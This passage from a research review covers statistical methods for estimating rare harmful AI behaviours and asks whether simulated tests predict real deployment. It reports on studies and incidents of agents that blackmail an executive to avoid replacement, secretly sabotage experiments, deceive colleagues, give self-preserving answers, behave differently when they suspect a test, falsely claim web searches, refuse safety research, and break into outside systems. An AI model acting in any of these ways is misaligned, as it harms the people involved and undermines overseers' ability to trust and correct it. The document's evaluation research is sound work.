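Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the left column but not in the right one. Some of the increase from left to right may come from errors by the language model that judged the replies. If it flagged one in every 10,000 harmless replies, about 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge made fewer such errors, at least on Olmo's replies.

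### Forecasting from near misses

An input that has never produced a strike may still have come close. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such near misses to forecast what will happen with many more inputs. They start from the elicitation probability, which is the probability that one fixed input produces a specified behaviour when the model's output is sampled. In a wargame, the inputs could be different versions of a crisis briefing, and the forecast would work like this:

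1. Draw m briefings at random from those the agent is likely to face, and measure the elicitation probability p of a strike for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p. It is −2.22 for a probability of 0.01%, −1.93 for 0.1% and 0.37 for 50%.
3. Rank the scores. The share of briefings that score at least as high as the k-th highest is S = k/m.
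4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores. The slope a is negative, because fewer briefings reach a higher score.
5. Extend the line to n briefings, where n is much larger than m.

For the last step, let Q be the score that only one briefing in n reaches. Then S = 1/n, and

log(1/n) = aQ + b

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a

Reversing the conversion in step 2 turns Q back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q)). The paper's formula has log n − b, but the line before it implies log n + b.

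Suppose a tester measures 1,000 briefings and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The tenth-highest briefing (S = 0.01) has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the highest (S = 0.001) has one of 0.1%. The line through these points has a = −8.00 and b = −22.38. For 100,000 briefings, log n is 11.51, so Q = −(11.51 − 22.38)/(−8.00) = −1.36, and the forecast is about 2%. With the misprinted sign it would be 99%. The full forecast is:

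| Number of briefings | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three kinds of risk. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n inputs, as in the table. The behaviour frequency is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. In this example, about one briefing in 26,000 would have more than a 1% chance of leading to a strike. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one strike if the agent answers every briefing once:

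1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one extreme action can be high even when each input is very unlikely to produce one. If each of 10,000 briefings independently has a 0.01% chance of producing a strike, the chance of at least one strike is about 63%.

### Why a straight line, and how accurate is it?

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a high level x is approximately

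S(x) ≈ e^(−(x − μ)/β)

where μ and β are constants. Taking logarithms gives log S ≈ −x/β + μ/β, which is a straight line. Jones and colleagues' reason for expecting a Gumbel distribution is an analogy: drawing more inputs is a little like training a model for longer, and training reduces a model's errors along a similar curve. That is not a proof, so the case for the method rests on how well its forecasts turn out.

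Jones and colleagues tested the straight-line method with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each question, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence instead of sampling replies. The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was wrong by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

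In a second experiment, closer to an agent simulation, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that each gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a personality and a field, such as sales or medicine. The model then answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or moving its own weights elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The errors were larger and closer together, at 14 and 18 points, when no system prompt in the small sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a tester most needs a forecast.

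These results support using the method for rough warnings. But it relies on ten data points, so an unusual sample can change the slope a lot, and the forecasts have no margins of error. It also can't predict the effect of a trigger unlike anything in the sample. If one briefing in 50,000 contains a phrase that always causes a strike, the ten riskiest of 1,000 ordinary briefings will usually give no sign of it. The tests extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample and drew both sets of inputs from the same source, but inputs in real use may differ.

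### Importance sampling

Forecasting requires an elicitation probability for each input, and that may itself be too small to measure by plain sampling. Importance sampling is a standard way to measure it. The tester draws replies from an altered model that produces the event more often, then corrects for the alteration by giving each reply a weight:

P(event) ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here x₁ to xₖ are replies from the altered model, and h is 1 if the reply shows the event and 0 if it doesn't. The original model produces reply xᵢ with probability p(xᵢ), and the altered model produces it with probability q(xᵢ). If a reply shows the event and the altered model is 500 times more likely than the original to produce it, that reply counts as 1/500 of an occurrence.

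The quality of the estimate depends on the altered model. Suppose an agent launches a missile strike with probability 0.0002 and an air strike with probability 0.0008, so that the true probability of a strike is 0.001. The table shows two altered models that both strike about half the time:

| | Original probability | Balanced altered model | Weight | Lopsided altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
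| Missile strike | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.0004 |
| Air strike | 0.0008 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 1.6 |

In 100 runs, the balanced model produces about 50 strikes. Each strike has a weight of 0.002, so the estimated probability is 50 × 0.002/100 = 0.001. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate, and plain sampling would take about 100,000 runs to reach the same precision.

The lopsided model also produces about 50 strikes in 100 runs, but there is a 95% chance that none of them is an air strike. The estimate is then about 0.0002, which is five times too low. In the other 5% of cases, a single air strike adds 1.6/100 and makes the estimate about 16 times too high. The average over many attempts is still exactly right, but a tester who makes only one attempt will usually get an estimate that is far too low and see no sign that air strikes are missing from it.

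Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the five open models in the earlier table. Their altered models gave harmful replies more often but stayed close enough to the originals to keep the importance weights from becoming extreme. The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to ordinary questions, and was most helpful for the rarest behaviours.

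The check is weak for the smallest probabilities because the reference values came from 10,000 plain samples. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 give a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%, and one gives about 0.0003% to 0.06%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which plain sampling had found no harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows that the method saves a lot of work for probabilities down to about one in 10,000, but it provides little evidence of the method's accuracy below that.

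### How rewording changes the tail

Angell and colleagues used a more efficient way to measure small probabilities to test how much those probabilities depend on wording. They had the model Grok-3 reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most dangerous of the 25 alternatives.

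That example compares the original with the worst of 25 wordings, so rewording typically changes the probability less. The one-in-8-million figure is also far too low for plain sampling to confirm. The high figures are better supported, because plain sampling from the riskiest wordings did produce harmful replies sooner.

Earlier sections described how a new layout or wording can shift an agent's average behaviour by tens of percentage points. The same kind of change can alter the probability of a rare action by a factor of a million, so 30,000 runs with one prompt in which the action never occurs may provide almost no evidence about its probability under another prompt that means the same thing.

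Researchers can estimate the risk for many wordings of a request. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose risk is at most τ, the chance that n new prompts include at least one above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. For example, if 99.9% of prompts have a risk of 1% or less, 1,000 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one above 1%. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. This test was fairly easy because the second group was only about twice as large as the first, and the random split could put different wordings of one request in both.

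### Four newer estimators

Researchers published several other methods in 2026. In July, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to Wu and Hilton's problem of estimating how often random inputs lead a model to produce a particular token. They use multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of the cases at each level go on to the next, six levels give a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million, but no step has to measure anything rarer than one in ten. Each case is a set of numbers from inside the model, just before it picks a token. At each level, the method discards the cases furthest from producing the target token, copies the rest and varies the copies.

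Parulekar and Liu also show that the best method depends on which errors matter most. Their method was generally more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. One of Wu and Hilton's methods, which tends to overestimate, did better when underestimates were penalized more. Under one such penalty, an estimate ten times too low is penalized 4.8 times as heavily as one ten times too high. This kind of penalty seems sensible for nuclear strikes, where a false alarm leads to extra testing and a missed danger could lead to war.

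In September, Yang and colleagues took importance sampling further by training the altered model. They train a copy of the original model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for differing too much from the original. They tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Most were simple, such as a certain word appearing in a text of 10 to 50 tokens, so the researchers could calculate the true probabilities independently. For events in GPT-2 Small rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of the estimates typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true value, with only 128 texts used after the copy was trained.

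Training a copy is worthwhile only for very rare events. For words with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used for training. For a sequence of three common words with a probability of 0.26%, it took about 60 times as much computation as plain sampling. Yang and colleagues also tested the approach from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which treats each text as a random path and explores by making local changes to it. In their test, this approach found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

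Another method from September needs no access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to define a distribution of prompts, score how severe each reply is, and concentrate on progressively more severe replies. The paper measures the probability of severe resource consumption in ten open-weight models, as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations.

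*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes the October method, which samples only from the original model but puts more computation into partial replies that look likely to lead to the rare event. Suppose 100 half-finished replies each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look as if they might turn toxic. The software replaces those two with 50 copies in total and keeps 50 of the other 98. The copies share the two replies' combined weight of 0.02, so each has a weight of 0.0004. If five copies end up toxic, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. Without the copying, if each of the two replies had a 10% chance of turning toxic, both would stay harmless 81% of the time and add nothing to the estimate.

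The improvement was modest. For toxic stories with a probability of about one in 80,000, the best version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and the standard deviation of its estimates was still larger than the probability itself. But the method works well when the definition of the event changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold until the event was 6.6 times as common, and reused the old samples. The best versions of their method gave estimates within about 2% of the reference value, while estimates from two methods that had targeted the original event were about 60% too low.

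The methods differ in what a tester must have and in how they go wrong:

| | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting (July) | Access to the model's internal numbers, and a single target token | It may explore internal states that no real text would produce |
| Trained copy (September) | The model's weights, and a signal that guides training towards the event | The copy may neglect some routes to the event |
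| Severity search (September) | Only the model's replies, and a score for their severity | The prompts may not resemble those in real use |
| Weighted ensemble (October) | The ability to copy and continue partial replies, and a sign of which are promising | With an uninformative sign, it is less efficient than plain sampling |

### From single replies to long simulations

Most of these tests used single replies from small open models. An agent in a wargame makes dozens of decisions, receives unpredictable results, and faces other agents that react to it. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, but they haven't tested it. The weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of its turns:

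w = Π p(xₜ | history)/q(xₜ | history)

The probabilities of the environment's random responses appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel out as long as the environment responds to the same actions in the same way. The same applies to any other agents that the tester leaves unaltered.

The length of a run is a bigger obstacle, because small differences in token probability multiply. Suppose the altered model makes every token on one route to a strike 5% less likely than the original does. A run that takes this route has a weight of 13 after 50 tokens and about 2 × 10²² after 1,000. An agent that reasons before acting can write 1,000 tokens in a single turn. The estimate will almost always miss such a route. A tester could use the altered model for only a small part of the run, but would need to know where a strike is likely to begin.

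Yang and colleagues obtained their true values with a calculation that may be more useful for wargames in which the agent chooses from a menu of actions. The tester plays ordinary games with the original model. For each game, they add up the probabilities that the agent chooses to strike at each decision, up to and including the first strike. A game with three decisions, with strike probabilities of 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.04%, contributes 0.1% even if no strike takes place. The average over many games is an unbiased estimate of the probability of a strike per game, because it adds up the chances that the first strike comes at each decision.

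Estimating the probability is simple when the agent answers with one letter and the tester can see the token probabilities. When the agent reasons first, its reasoning may have settled the choice before it writes the letter, so the tester has to return to the same point in the game many times and let the agent reason afresh. The estimate can also be far too low if the tester's sample misses the dangerous games. If almost all the risk lies in the one game in 1,000 where the crisis spirals out of control, a sample of 300 games has a 74% chance of including no such game.

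The weighted ensemble method, which copies runs that get close to a rare event, could help estimate the probability of an extreme action. Liu and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the method is unbiased for a broad class of random processes, so it should also work on whole simulations if the software can save and restore everything, including each agent's memory. Suppose 5% of games reach conventional war and 2% of those end in a nuclear strike, so the overall probability of a strike is 0.1%. A tester could play 200 games, of which about ten would reach war, and continue each of those ten 30 times from that point. The 300 continuations would produce about six strikes, as many as would be expected from 6,000 full games.

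The 300 continuations share ten histories, so they are not 300 independent games. The estimate that 5% of games reach war has a standard error of about 31% of its value, and adding more continuations doesn't reduce it. The tester also has to continue some of the peaceful games, with their proper weights, because an agent might launch a strike without a war.

Forecasts from near misses have a similar problem when decisions are not independent. The ten riskiest decisions in a set of wargames could all come from one game in which two agents provoked each other, and a line fitted to them would describe that game rather than the tail of all games. Taking only the riskiest decision from each game would avoid this. The forecast would still apply only to the same agents playing one another, because a new opponent could lead to situations absent from the sample.

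Finally, every estimator needs a definition of the event and a way to recognise it. When an agent chooses from a menu, launching a nuclear weapon is easy to detect. In a staged workplace, an agent with an email account might cause serious harm in a way that no one thought to list, and a low estimate for deleting files doesn't show that such harm is unlikely. A language model acting as judge can recognise a broader range of harm, but its mistakes can outnumber rare events. If it wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000, then 10,000 runs will produce about ten false alarms, compared with about one real case of an event with a probability of one in 10,000. People can read the eleven or so flagged runs to remove the false alarms, but there are too many other runs to read for harm that the judge missed.

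## Does behaviour in a simulation predict behaviour in real use?

An agent's behaviour in a simulation can be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use, even when the simulation measures it precisely. The simulated situation may differ from the real one, and the model may act differently because it detects that it is being tested.

A difference in the situation matters because a staged test usually measures a conditional probability. Each situation that could lead to a harmful action contributes

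P(situation) × P(action | situation)

to the rate in real use, and the test estimates only the second factor. If an agent blackmails someone in 96% of runs of a scenario, and one real assignment in a million resembles that scenario, it accounts for about one blackmail attempt per million assignments. Other situations might contribute more, and the test leaves them out.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that its situation is a test or has been constructed. It distorts a result only if it changes what the model does. Suppose an agent deletes records in 2% of the runs in which it suspects a test and in 10% of the others. If it suspects a test in 60% of simulated runs but only 5% of real assignments, it will delete records in 5.2% of simulated runs and 9.6% of real assignments. Researchers therefore need to know both how often a model recognises a test and how much that changes its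 behaviour.

### Awareness that a model doesn't mention

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers usually measure awareness of being tested by having another language model search that reasoning for remarks about it, but this misses any awareness the model doesn't write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, that show how large this gap could be. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 11.0% of cases, and its successor, Opus 4.6, in 2.3%. But when the institute asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%.

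The newer model would seem less aware to anyone who looked only at the reasoning. Asking a model afterwards is also an imperfect measure, because the question may make it notice something that didn't affect its earlier behaviour.

Some researchers instead look for unspoken awareness in a model's internal numbers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the model's internal numbers for the two prompts gives a direction from "real" to "test". In all six open models, at the best layer, a random test question scored as more test-like than a random real conversation more than 70% of the time.

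This score barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, which left few answers that did to correlate with the score. The direction might also reflect ordinary differences between benchmark questions and chats, such as tidier wording.

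To check such methods, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues tried to make this visible by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, while keeping the subject out of its reasoning. They then applied three families of detection methods to the model's internal numbers, and none predicted the symbol consistently better than chance.

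However, the symbol is a doubtful label for agent simulations. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to a general-knowledge test but in only 0.2% of runs of staged workplace scenarios. When the prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation, the workplace figure rose only to 0.4%. Before the training, Qwen had mentioned an evaluation in 13.5% of those scenarios. The symbol seems to be a much better indicator of exam-like questions than of the model's suspicion that a scenario is staged.

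### What gives a simulation away

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used records of real work to find out which parts of a simulation look artificial. The study tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. Another language model played the user and made up the results of the tested model's tool calls. To make the simulation convincing, the researchers copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

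AISI's own staff use Claude Code, so the researchers could reconstruct real sessions from its logs. They had a language model summarise the task in each session, then ran those tasks in the simulation. That gave them three sets of transcripts:

| | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Staff sessions | Real | Real |
| Replayed staff tasks | Real | Simulated |
| Sabotage tests | Invented | Simulated |

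If a model can tell the replayed tasks from the staff sessions, there must be some cue in the simulated environment. If it can identify only the sabotage tests, the cue is more likely to be in the task.

Souly and colleagues measured prompted awareness in two ways. They showed a model two transcripts from different sets and asked which was more likely to be an evaluation. They also loaded a single transcript as though the model had just produced it, then asked the model whether it had been in an evaluation. To measure unprompted awareness, they had a language model search the transcripts for mentions of testing, and people reviewed the ones it flagged.

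The simulated environment was fairly convincing. When asked to tell a staff session from a replayed task, the best model, the Opus 4.5 preview, was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Models spotted the sabotage tests more easily, often citing their high stakes and sensitive subjects. Better tools can't fix this, because current agents rarely get such assignments. If they start to get them, the same features should make agents equally suspicious in real use, and the test would become more representative.

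The Opus 4.5 preview mentioned the possibility of a test unprompted in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. The rates for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but Souly and colleagues couldn't see its reasoning. The model running the simulation could rewind a conversation when the agent became suspicious and try a different approach. Counting only the final version of each conversation would miss some of the cases where the agent suspected a test, so they report several rates.

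The simulated runs contained no confirmed sabotage. An automated judge flagged a few, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview did often refuse to help with the safety research. In AISI's real work, Sonnet 4.5 also refused to format some text about the test scenarios and, on another occasion, to help edit transcripts for research on evaluation awareness. These two anecdotes can't confirm how often the models refuse, but they show that the refusals weren't limited to the simulation. The lack of sabotage hasn't been checked against real use in this way, and a model that sabotages work only when it is confident of escaping detection could have passed.

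### Blackmail when the model said the situation was real

Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, in which an agent chooses harmful actions for itself, for instance to avoid being replaced, is the best-known evidence that a model's behaviour varies with its view of its situation. In the main scenario, an agent with access to a company's email learns that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one version, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before doing anything else, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment.

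Opus 4 concluded that it was in an evaluation in 64.8% of 500 runs, and it blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of those. It concluded that the situation was real in 21.4% of the runs, and it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those. It reached no conclusion in the remaining runs.

This comparison doesn't cleanly show that treating the situation as real made the model more likely to blackmail, because Anthropic didn't control when the model treated it as real. Whatever led the model to call the situation real might also have led it to blackmail. For example, an early focus on the threat of replacement could plausibly have led to both. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's written reasoning may also misrepresent how it reached its decision.

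A better comparison is between runs with and without the instruction to consider whether the situation was real, since the researchers controlled which runs included it. Without the instruction, Opus 4 blackmailed in 96% of runs of the main scenario and in 86% of runs of a version without a conflict over goals. With it, the overall rate can't have been higher than 30%, even if every run in which the model reached no conclusion ended in blackmail. Raising the possibility of a test seems to have reduced blackmail a lot. However, the instruction may also have made the model more careful in general, which would help explain why the rate was only 55.1% when it decided that the situation was real.

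Anthropic repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make its own models more likely to behave harmfully, and it removed the obvious alternatives. For example, the executive's colleagues had already failed to change his mind, and the chief executive was unreachable. So the 96% was not a forecast for ordinary offices. At the time, Anthropic knew of no case of such behaviour in real use.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the blackmail scenarios. That is encouraging, although newer models could have read about such a famous test. The update also describes new scenarios. In one, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment it has to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs: 7 of the 12 in which it mentioned a possible evaluation and 4 of the other 8. Opus 4's blackmail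 showed the opposite pattern, but 20 runs are far too few to show a difference.

### Deception in an ordinary office

In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), personal agents use a simulated company's messaging system to divide up a team's work. Two employees, Alice and Carol, have each told friends in confidence that they won't work with Bob, who has harassed them, but one of them must work with him. When colleagues ask for reasons, an agent can't be honest, keep the secret and get its employee a task without Bob all at once. The study ran each of seven open-weight models ten times. Of the 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob, 107 gave false or misleading reasons.

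Taraz and colleagues then looked for evaluation awareness in the reasoning of all 350 agents, five in each run. GPT-5.6 Sol did the judging in three stages:

1. It flagged agents whose reasoning seemed to treat the world as constructed.
2. It listed every sentence responsible and labelled its subject, such as the purpose of the scenario, how the environment runs, or whether the people are real.
3. It reread each sentence in context and rejected those that made sense within the story.

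The last stage kept only 38% of the 3,768 listed sentences, because a statement such as "I'm event-driven" is simply true of an office assistant that responds to messages. The first stage had flagged 40% of the agents, but in the end only 26% were classed as suspecting an evaluation. Two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of the 90 agents in that group. Another 11% of all agents noticed only that the environment was simulated, usually because the clock moved forward whenever they used a tool.

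Among Alice's and Carol's agents, 34 of the 41 that suspected an evaluation were deceptive (83%), compared with 66 of the 89 that showed no awareness (74%). Taraz and colleagues rule out a large effect. If the agents were independent, a 95% interval for the difference would run from 6 percentage points less deception to 23 points more. This makes a large reduction unlikely but doesn't rule out a considerable increase. The true interval is probably wider, because the agents in a run influence one another.

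Suspicion wasn't randomly assigned here either. Most of the suspicious agents ran on DeepSeek models, which deceived at similar rates whether or not they suspected a test. The comparison also misses any agent that recognised the test without mentioning it.

### Changing awareness directly

Researchers can avoid this sorting problem by directly changing a model's awareness of being tested. Steering, for example, adds a direction, such as the one from "real" to "test", to the model's internal numbers while it writes. Heidari and colleagues found that steering made models mention being tested more often, but they didn't measure whether it changed the models' decisions.

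*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) does report an effect on decisions. Steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B towards awareness of being tested reduced its rate of self-preserving answers from 56.7% to 39.9%. Steering it away from awareness changed little, which may be because there was little to remove, since only 0.8% of its unsteered answers contained words associated with awareness. The drop is consistent with the model behaving better when it detects a test. But steering could also have made the model more cautious or disrupted its reasoning. Steering it in an unrelated direction with the same strength would help to rule out these explanations.

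Other experiments have found effects of different sizes. Donnelly and colleagues cite one in which adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which the same kind of edit had at most small effects on open-weight models. In a third, the effects of steering differed between models in both direction and size. No one can yet use a measured rate of awareness to correct a test result.

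### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on evaluation tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had coordinated through channels outside their intended environment. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) asked in *OpenAI-HuggingFace* whether existing tests could have predicted this behaviour.

OpenAI's agents had correctly recognised that they were in a well-known public evaluation, but the systems they broke into were real. Taraz and colleagues mention an AISI report on another incident, in which agents acting on the real internet repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation. A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better if it believes its conduct is being judged, but it may behave worse if it believes its skill is being judged or that nothing around it is real.

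Slocum and colleagues divided the incident into four behaviours and built a separate simulation for each:

- Writing to shared infrastructure in ways its owners hadn't intended.
- Asking other agents for help.
- Sharing solutions and security weaknesses with other agents.
- Using a shared weakness to reach an outside system.

The researchers ran each of the four simulations 64 times with each of several publicly available models, though safety restrictions prevented some models from completing all four. Attempts to reach outside systems were very common. Requests for help were rare, but became much more frequent when the researchers added one line to the prompt telling the agent that it had been trained to collaborate with other agents.

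Models also differed greatly, even within one family. In the simulation about sharing weaknesses, GLM 5.2 reasoned about the other agents in 2% of runs, while GLM 5.3 did so in 92% and often then shared what it had found.

The replica differed from the original in three main ways. Its environments were simpler, which may have led agents to concentrate on the few routes available and so raised the rates. The other agents were scripted, so the replica couldn't reproduce how real agents respond to one another. In the simulation about asking for help, the researchers also had to invent the notes left by other agents, and the results depended heavily on those notes.

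Agents in the replica, too, often suspected they were being tested, most commonly on whether they would make up missing data. In one simulation, GLM 5.2 expressed concern about fabricating data in 47 of 64 runs but about hacking in only 2. Some agents found the scoring program and concluded that asking for help, the misbehaviour being tested, would raise their score. The researchers excluded those runs from the results.

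The reproduction shows that public models are capable of each behaviour, but it doesn't show that a test would have predicted the incident. Slocum and colleagues write that they succeeded by hand only because they knew what to look for. An automated tester later produced all four behaviours with little or no information about the original environment, but it still needed short descriptions of them. Four separate simulations also can't give the probability of the whole chain, which developed over many thousands of runs.

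Other companies' records of real behaviour are also incomplete. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A set of transcripts that the search had missed contained a fourth.

OpenAI had a similar surprise with a model built to work alone for long periods. In a statement quoted on the blog thezvi, the company said that limited internal use had revealed unwanted behaviour that its evaluations "had not captured". OpenAI paused internal use and built new evaluations from the failures. It reports that improving the model's results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. Gains on a useful test should carry over to real use in this way, but OpenAI also changed the model's training and monitoring, so it is hard to know how much the evaluations contributed.

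### Predictions checked after release

The most direct way to check whether a test predicts real behaviour is to record how often a behaviour occurs in the test before a model's release, then measure how often it occurs in real use afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated judge counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After the release, the same judge counted them in real conversations with the new model.

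This method narrows both gaps because the situations come from real use. When asked to identify evaluations, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for traditional tests.

The researchers fixed their main predictions for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They also applied the method to earlier releases. Among kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. A traditional test of prompts that had caused trouble before was right in 7.

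Predicted and observed rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That sounds more impressive than it is, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. A forecast that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model could also produce a high correlation, so it is a better standard of comparison. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat it only about half the time:

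| Change in the real rate | Kinds of misbehaviour | Simulation closer than "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 11 | 8 |
| By less than that | 9 | 3 |
| All | 20 | 11 |

On the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, the simulation was no more accurate overall than a forecast of no change (p = 0.66). It did better where rates had changed a lot, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly there, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot.

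The simulation greatly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their biggest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product. When they removed the effect of those differences, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that in agent simulations, an inaccurately simulated tool can matter more than a slightly outdated set of users.

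The method is harder to apply to agents, because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues tried it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using a language model to supply the tools' responses. They then had another model guess which of two sessions was real. It picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the model supplying the responses had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and other aids. A rate of 50% would mean the guesses were no better than chance. The simulated sessions therefore look realistic, which is necessary for a good forecast but doesn't guarantee one.

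People without access to private conversations can use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons.

### What would count as predictive success

Williams and colleagues judge a forecast by three standards. The forecast should include every important kind of misbehaviour that later appears, predict whether each kind will become more or less common, and come close to the actual rates. A test can meet one standard and fail another. A scenario designed to provoke misbehaviour might greatly exaggerate how often agents blackmail people but still rank two models correctly. That would be enough to choose between the models, but not to decide whether either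 is safe to release.

A convincing forecast must also be specific enough to be proved wrong. The forecaster should fix the rate, a margin of error and the method of counting before the release, and state which users and tasks the forecast covers. For example, a forecast of 5 to 20 cases per 100,000 coding sessions in the first month would be wrong if the real rate were 60. Forecasts should also be more accurate than assuming no change, across all the behaviours tracked and not just those that changed.

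For most of the simulations in this field, no one has compared a model's behaviour in the simulation with its behaviour in real use. In wargames, the most important comparison isn't available, because no language model has had the authority to launch a nuclear weapon. Researchers could instead test whether a wargame predicts milder decisions that people can observe, such as how often a model recommends a threat when officials use it to prepare for a real negotiation. Accurate predictions would make the wargame more credible, but its forecasts of nuclear use would still be untested.

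## How should an evaluation be designed so that its result holds beyond one set-up?

Most researchers can't compare a simulation with real use, but they can check whether its result holds with a different prompt, model or scaffold. They have to plan this check before the first run, because no later analysis can estimate the effect of a choice they never varied.

Suppose a team wants to know whether agents cooperate more in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma if they can exchange one message before the game. A sound design has seven steps:

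1. State the claim and the reference point. "One message raises cooperation by at least 10 percentage points, compared with the same game without messages" is specific enough to be wrong. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which comes from a group of government-backed testing bodies, advises evaluators to define in advance exactly what they are measuring and what they are leaving out.
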